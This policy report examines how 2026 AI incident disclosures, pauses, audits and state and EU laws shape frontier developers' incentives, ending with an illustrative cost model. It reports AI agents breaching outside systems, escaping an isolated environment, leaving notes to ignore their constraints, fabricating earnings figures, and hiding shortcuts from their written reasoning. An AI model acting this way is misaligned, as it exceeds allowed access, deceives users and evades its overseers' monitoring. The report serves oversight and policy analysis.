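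Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company said that it considered the episode similar to others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for deciding what to report.

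If the employees are right, the silence overlapped with the investigations, as one would expect if legal pressure makes companies more secretive. But OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to avoid more bad publicity just before it launched a new model, Astra.

The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Two members of Congress, who had only sent OpenAI a letter asking about similar incidents after the Hugging Face breach, said the company had refused to answer.

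The contrast suggests that a legal duty can get information that a request cannot, but the duty achieved much less if OpenAI reported to the EU only after the researchers had published. It was also unclear whether the duty applied, since The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode did not fit neatly into either of the EU code's reporting categories.

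### OpenAI's reporting framework and its request for new rules

OpenAI's promised framework appeared on September 16, together with reports on six more incidents. In one, a model repeatedly left notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. In another, a model made up earnings figures after failing to find the real ones. None was as serious as the Hugging Face breach, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

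Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case for review. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

These deadlines are an improvement on OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which the company called "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Its six reports included behavior dating back to October 2025. But complex cases involving other organizations will generally take longer, and those cases are the most likely to lead to a lawsuit. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose an incident. Under another voluntary program, the EPA's Audit Policy, companies disclosed mostly minor violations.

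OpenAI also asked for rules that would bind everyone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. Before that, Chris Lehane had taken part in early conversations about a political network to resist AI rules.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had also asked California to require developers to notify an organization in writing when their model, during development or testing, gets past the organization's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or data. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face breach but probably not the wiki, which anyone could edit. It would not require developers to tell the public. None of the four bills, as Lehane describes them, would change which incidents developers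 must report under SB 53.

The investigations may have persuaded OpenAI to ask for clearer rules, but Lehane attributed the new endorsements to a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since rules for all frontier developers would impose the same costs on its competitors. In October, OpenAI repeated the request in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which urged governments to make frontier developers secure their systems.

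### What other developers disclosed

As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. Anthropic had reported in April that an early version of its Mythos model reached the wider internet after a researcher challenged it to break out of an isolated system. According to a headline on Fox Business, Anthropic also said its models had accessed the systems of three real organizations during tests.

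*Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Arámburo and Khanna, 2026) mentions that Reuters was reporting similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta by late August. The attorneys general had written only to OpenAI. That might reflect the severity of OpenAI's breach, but it also gives a competitor with a smaller incident some reason to hope nobody will ask about it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) discloses that a training run accidentally penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Outsiders probably would not have discovered this, so publishing it is better evidence of openness than admitting a breach that the victim has already reported.

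A lack of reported incidents is much harder to interpret. A developer that has reported no containment failures may have good controls, may not have noticed its failures, or may be hiding them. Outsiders faced the same problem under New York City's hiring law.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the months after the breach. The table lists the main cases. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error.

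| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | The breach, and the hacking abilities of the coming Astra model |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests |
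| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

On July 21, almost two weeks before the state attorneys general wrote their letter, OpenAI said it was tightening controls on its research systems even though this slowed its work. The August pause came after the letter, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* opens with two other reasons for concern, the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. A company might not admit to acting under legal pressure, but OpenAI went beyond the attorneys general's request to stop one kind of test by also pausing some training.

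OpenAI invested more in safety during this time. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning, and accepted what it called significant costs and delays to its research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

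Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more than writing a new policy would have, because the company gave up a planned October release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers would also dislike these faults, so OpenAI might have shelved the model even without government scrutiny. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

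Anthropic's delay is the hardest to explain as a response to an investigation, because Dario Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted it. Memory of the June export control order may have played a part, but there is no direct evidence of this. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to improve its security.

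Both companies also faced other pressures. Reuters was already calling OpenAI "IPO-bound" in August, and Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19. A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to avoid another public accident. OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms from its products, and eight more states sued it in October over ChatGPT's safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

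Staff resignations added to the pressure on AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). Because so many pressures affected the two companies, nobody can tell how much of their extra caution came from the state investigations.

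The pause pledges in the Future of Life Institute's index were weakened before the attorneys general sent their letter, since KQED described the changes in July, so the same investigations probably didn't cause them. OpenAI and Anthropic then held back more work than the weakened pledges might have led people to expect. SB 53 may encourage this combination of weaker pledges and restraint because it gives developers a reason to promise less.

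### What outside reviewers could see

After the breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and set the terms of their review. According to Nolan's article on the wiki, the reviewers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices and could examine roughly the week around the breach. They could not examine a related compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that period. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR must consider whether tough scrutiny could lose them future access.

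Later arrangements gave outsiders more freedom. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will publish independently. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

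METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows why such access matters. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, as the company claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

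Anthropic's public report gave readers too favorable an impression of its monitoring. The company may have had security reasons for leaving out the examples, and it did show them to METR, which published its conclusions. A company that fears investigators could find this arrangement attractive because it gets expert criticism without publishing every detail. Investigators may still be able to demand the same records.

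### A lawsuit over slowing down

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown in AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

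This is a private lawsuit rather than a crackdown, but it makes caution legally risky, as the Pentagon's label did for Anthropic. The risk is greatest when developers act together. A developer that delays only its own model faces little antitrust risk.

The companies seem to have kept speaking out despite the suit. In October, OpenAI publicly called for "collective action among frontier labs" to help safety keep pace with capabilities. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

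But public proposals are safer than private talks, where outsiders would struggle to see any effect. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed regulatory guidance. Regulators could use it to tell developers which safety discussions are lawful without also protecting an agreement to raise prices.

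## How rules for frontier AI could reward safety work

American officials dealt with frontier developers in 2026 mostly through export controls, procurement law and state consumer protection statutes, all written for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare this to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make later changes harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

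Evidence from other industries suggests six features that could make rules reward caution more, whoever enforces them: published triggers for intervention, steady inspection, lower penalties for faults that developers report and repair, heavier penalties for concealment, equal duties for competitors, and a right to notice and appeal. Nobody has tried all six together on AI developers, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

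### Published triggers for intervention

When a regulator publishes a trigger, developers know in advance which finding or event will lead to which government action. For example, a regulator could announce that developers have five days to fix any jailbreak that lets a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack, and that it will suspend the model only if the fix fails. A developer could then estimate how much a safeguard lowers the risk of suspension, which was nearly impossible before the June export control order.

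OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of Italy publishing its conditions, and Stern found that delays for new medical devices shrank when regulators issued objective guidance. These cases suggest that companies act faster when they know what a regulator wants, but they don't show that anyone can write a good trigger for a catastrophic risk.

A legal definition of frontier AI can be clear and still cover the wrong models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. New York and Illinois both set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training, but training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

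John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The state laws largely take this approach. They require each large developer to publish a framework with its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and penalize it for breaking that framework. This helps keep the thresholds current, but a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising little. An agency could instead set the thresholds and revise them every year, giving developers enough notice to plan.

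Clear standards might also encourage developers to do only the minimum. But if their test results vary, developers might aim to exceed the standards by some margin, as the paper mills did.

Suppose a regulator allows a model to complete at most 10% of a set of dangerous tasks, and results typically vary by about 3 percentage points from test to test. A developer that aims for exactly 10% fails half the time, while one that aims for 5% fails about 5% of the time. If failing costs $50 million, the safer target saves about $23 million on average. This incentive works only if the developer can't repeat the official test until it passes.

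### Steady inspection

Regular inspections remind managers of enforcement, so the regulator doesn't have to start again after each quiet period. The effect of a single fine on the paper mills faded quickly, and Gunningham and colleagues found that sustained inspection mattered more to managers. But inspections shouldn't be too predictable, because students in the tax experiments seem to have learned to exploit regular audits. A regulator could promise several inspections a year without revealing the dates or which safeguards it will test.

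Illinois has gone furthest toward regular inspection in the United States. The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The trade group CCIA opposed a similar proposal in New York, arguing that mandatory audits would create "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". The costs are hard to avoid, but METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders with access can find weaknesses that don't appear in a company's public report. A more serious problem is that a developer with a vague framework could easily pass an Illinois audit, which checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework.

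A regulator also needs enough staff to evaluate models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it lacked the staff to meet its deadline, developers could go ahead without waiting for the evaluation. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

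Frequent contact can also make inspectors too friendly with the companies they inspect. This risk, known as regulatory capture, is unusually high in AI because there are few companies, they know much more than the regulator, and they can offer inspectors well-paid jobs. After the June order, Anthropic promised to provide staff and computing power for joint testing with the government. This could improve the tests but also leave officials dependent on the company.

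Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want next year's contract. The regulator could assign auditors instead. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

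The industry can fund the regulator without giving any one company control over the regulator. New York and Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of running their programs. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors remain independent of developers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

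### Lower penalties for faults that developers report

A penalty discount for self-reporting works only if a developer expects to lose less by reporting a violation than by staying silent. The record of the chemical plants that reported their own violations is encouraging, though it doesn't prove that reporting made them safer.

The details of a reporting duty matter as much as the discount. Arnold and Llerena suggest a developer could send a simple notice during an emergency and a full report once it has dealt with the problem. They would also let companies submit anonymized reports covering several incidents, so governments can learn from problems without punishing whoever found them. They warn that if only a risk assessment triggers a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to skip assessments or do them badly.

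The EU AI Act already includes a duty to report AI incidents, but uncertainty about its scope weakens that duty. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and recommends a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

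A safe harbor could go further and protect companies from lawsuits, which often worry them more than fines. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that negligently skipped an obvious test could therefore avoid liability for a critical harm if it had published both documents.

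Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that complying with federal rules should not give developers immunity from liability or a presumption against it. The Institute for Security and Technology also sees liability, without a blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

A narrower safe harbor avoids much of this problem. The regulator could waive most of its own fine if a developer reports a fault within a few days and repairs it, but still allow victims to sue. The EPA's Audit Policy worked roughly this way and excluded repeated violations and serious harm. A law could also stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while letting them prove the same facts from other records. That would make reporting less risky for the developer without reducing its liability for the accident. A developer that fears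 losing customers might still not report.

People's willingness to report mistakes also depends on who receives the reports. Pilots were more willing to report their mistakes to NASA than to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In New York, AI developers will report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing the reports to the attorney general. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so developers need to worry less about publicity, but the attorney general, who can sue them, may still read the reports.

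### Protection for outside researchers

Independent researchers can make concealment less attractive by finding faults that a developer missed or hid. Many hesitate because testing a model's safeguards can break a company's terms of service, and the company may then close their accounts or sue them. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take either action against researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

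Such promises could shelter an attacker who claims to be a researcher. Conditions can reduce this risk by requiring researchers to tell the developer privately, leave other people's data alone, and give the developer time to fix the fault before publishing a working attack. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise after an embarrassing discovery, so a law would protect researchers better.

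Laws in New York and Illinois let the public report incidents to the state, but neither law protects outsiders from legal action over how they found a fault. Illinois gives employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents protections that independent researchers lack. These employees can report a danger anonymously inside the company, which must update them every month on its investigation.

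### Heavier penalties for concealment

A developer has little reason to report a fault if the penalty for hiding it is no higher than the penalty for the fault itself. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whether the developer failed to report an incident or broke its own safety framework.

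Suppose a developer breaks its framework, hides the resulting incident, and faces separate penalties for the two violations. If someone discovers the incident, the developer pays whatever reporting would have cost, plus up to $3 million for concealment. With a 1 in 4 chance of discovery, reporting is cheaper on average only if it would cost less than $1 million. At $1 million, hiding the incident has the same average cost, a quarter of $4 million. A week of bad publicity could easily cost a frontier developer more than $1 million.

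New York's original law would have given developers a stronger incentive to report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment reduced them. With a $30 million penalty, a developer facing the same odds would report as long as doing so cost it less than $10 million. The EU can impose much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion. The same limit applies to breaking safety duties and giving regulators misleading answers, so officials must decide whether to punish concealment more heavily.

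Heavy penalties for concealment could punish companies that honestly misjudged whether they had to report something. They could also discourage testing, since a company can't conceal what it never learned. To avoid the first problem, the penalty should apply only when a company knowingly withholds information. New York's rule against misleading statements already exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

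Solving the second problem requires a duty to test. In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, so a developer that investigates slowly can delay the deadline. This is harder to do when a regulator specifies which tests developers must run and sometimes repeats those tests itself.

### Equal duties for competitors

If every frontier developer must run the same tests and fix the same kinds of faults, a careful developer loses less business by delaying a release. Models of AI races support this fairly well, since firms in them cut precautions mainly because a rival might finish first. Laufer and colleagues modeled a developer and a company that adapts its AI, and found a similar benefit when both had to meet minimum safety standards, although they didn't include rival frontier developers.

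State laws may already set a common US standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to meet the strictest standard shared by California, New York and Illinois wherever they operate. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state, so it also covers foreign companies that sell there.

The New York and Illinois laws treat developers unequally, reserving most duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it sells anything. While its revenue is below that threshold, it must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

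Extending every duty to small companies would protect the largest developers from competition, because a legal team that is a minor expense for OpenAI could consume much of a start-up's budget. A fairer rule would base duties on what a model can do and have the government run the most expensive tests for small developers. No state can impose the same duties on a foreign developer that sells nothing in the United States, so some pressure to race would remain.

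More competition might also make it harder for regulators to get reliable information from better-informed firms, as it does in a model by Callander and Li that Guerreiro and colleagues cite. Equal duties wouldn't remove that difficulty, which is another reason for inspectors to run some tests themselves.

### Notice and appeal

Before a government acts against a developer, it can explain what the developer did wrong and let the developer respond. An independent judge can quickly review the decision afterward. Written reasons for the decision also help competitors, which otherwise have to guess whether the penalized company was careless, unlucky or unpopular, as they did after the June order.

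No study shows that a right of appeal makes companies spend more on safety. The argument for this effect rests on models in which companies invest less in care when penalties seem random. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) makes a separate argument, that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

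The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. This power is meant for emergencies in which an appeal could take too long, such as attackers already using a model to shut down hospitals. It could come with deadlines. For example, a suspension could end after three days unless officials gave written reasons, and after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Some evidence might have to stay secret, but a judge with a security clearance could examine it.

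### The law in December 2026

Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law is in force yet. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed its law on July 6, 2026. Most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later (Wilson Sonsini). The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and its enforcement powers followed on August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

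The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. In June, an executive order set up a review framework for frontier models, which *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) calls the first at the federal level. In October, the White House and several leading companies added a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation.

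| Feature | New York | Illinois | European Union | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published triggers | Developers set their own thresholds | The same, from 2028 | Extra duties for the riskiest models; officials can demand changes or withdrawal over serious risks | None in statute |
| Steady inspection | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly summaries, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Officials can demand information and evaluate models, with no fixed schedule | Mostly voluntary testing |
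| Discount for self-reporting | None | None | No fixed discount | None specific to AI |
| Heavier penalty for concealment | No, the limits are the same | No, the limits are the same | No, the limit is the same | No AI-specific penalty |
| Equal duties | Most apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same | Apply to the riskiest models sold in the EU, whatever the company's revenue | Voluntary commitments bind nobody |
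| Notice and appeal | The attorney general must sue to collect most penalties | The same | A hearing before a fine, then review by the EU's top court | Depends on which law officials use |

The states give developers the strongest notice and appeal protections, because a court decides most penalties. The EU has by far the largest fines and can demand information at any time, although its evaluation unit was small when its powers began. Illinois is the only one of the four that requires a yearly audit. None of the four offers developers a definite reward for reporting their own faults.

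The FRONTIER Act would fill some gaps in federal regulation. Developers would have to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The bill would also create the first public federal registry of large frontier developers. But it would override new state laws on outside audits and incident reporting, so a weak federal rule could prevent a state from adopting a stronger one. Londoño (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a president who prefers light regulation could also veto any such bill.

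### A fault found a week before release

Suppose a developer discovers, a week before launch, that a simple jailbreak lets beginners use its new model to break into company networks. Fixing the problem will take four weeks. The developer can report it and delay the launch, fix it without telling anyone, or launch on time and say nothing.

New York's law probably wouldn't require an incident report, because nobody has been hurt and the fault appeared in a test. The company would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments at launch, and releasing the model might violate the company's own framework. But the penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million, too little to affect the decision much.

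The numbers below are invented for illustration. They compare an ad hoc regime, in which the government acts without published rules, with one that has all six features, including a duty to report serious faults that a developer finds before release.

| Assumption | Ad hoc regime | Regime with six features |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the repair | $10 million | $10 million |
| Business lost during the delay | $60 million | $20 million |
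| Chance that reporting leads to a $200 million shutdown | 30% | 5% |
| Fines, lawsuits and lost customers after reporting | $10 million | $5 million |
| Chance that someone discovers a secret repair | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that someone discovers an unrepaired fault | 20% | 40% |
| Extra penalty for concealment | None | $100 million |

The delay costs less in the second regime because competitors must run the same tests and make the same repairs. Published triggers and a right to respond make a shutdown after a report less likely. Inspectors and protected researchers are more likely to discover a hidden fault. If someone discovers a secret repair, the company loses $50 million, and if someone discovers an unrepaired fault, it loses $300 million, before any extra penalty for concealment. The expected total costs are then:

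| Choice | Ad hoc regime | Regime with six features |
|---|---|---|
| Report, delay and repair | $140 million | $45 million |
| Delay and repair in secret | $75 million | $75 million |
| Launch on time and say nothing | $60 million | $160 million |

Under the ad hoc regime, a company that cares only about profit would launch the dangerous model. Reporting the fault would let it ask government testers for help and avoid a later scandal, but the risk of a shutdown would outweigh those benefits. Under rules with the six features, the company would report the fault and repair it before launch. It would still lose $45 million, but every other choice would cost more.

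Adding only some of the features may not lead the company to report the fault. If competitors faced equal duties but nothing else changed from the ad hoc regime, a secret repair would cost $35 million and become the cheapest choice. Customers would get a safer model, but the government and other developers would learn nothing about the fault. If the government added only the $100 million penalty for concealment, launching on time would cost $80 million and remain the cheapest choice. That penalty alone would have to exceed $650 million before the company would report.

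Even with all six features, reporting is the cheapest option only if the fines, lawsuits and lost customers that follow cost the company less than $35 million. The regulator can waive its own fine, but it can't stop large customers from leaving, and losing one or two could lead the company to make the repair in secret instead.
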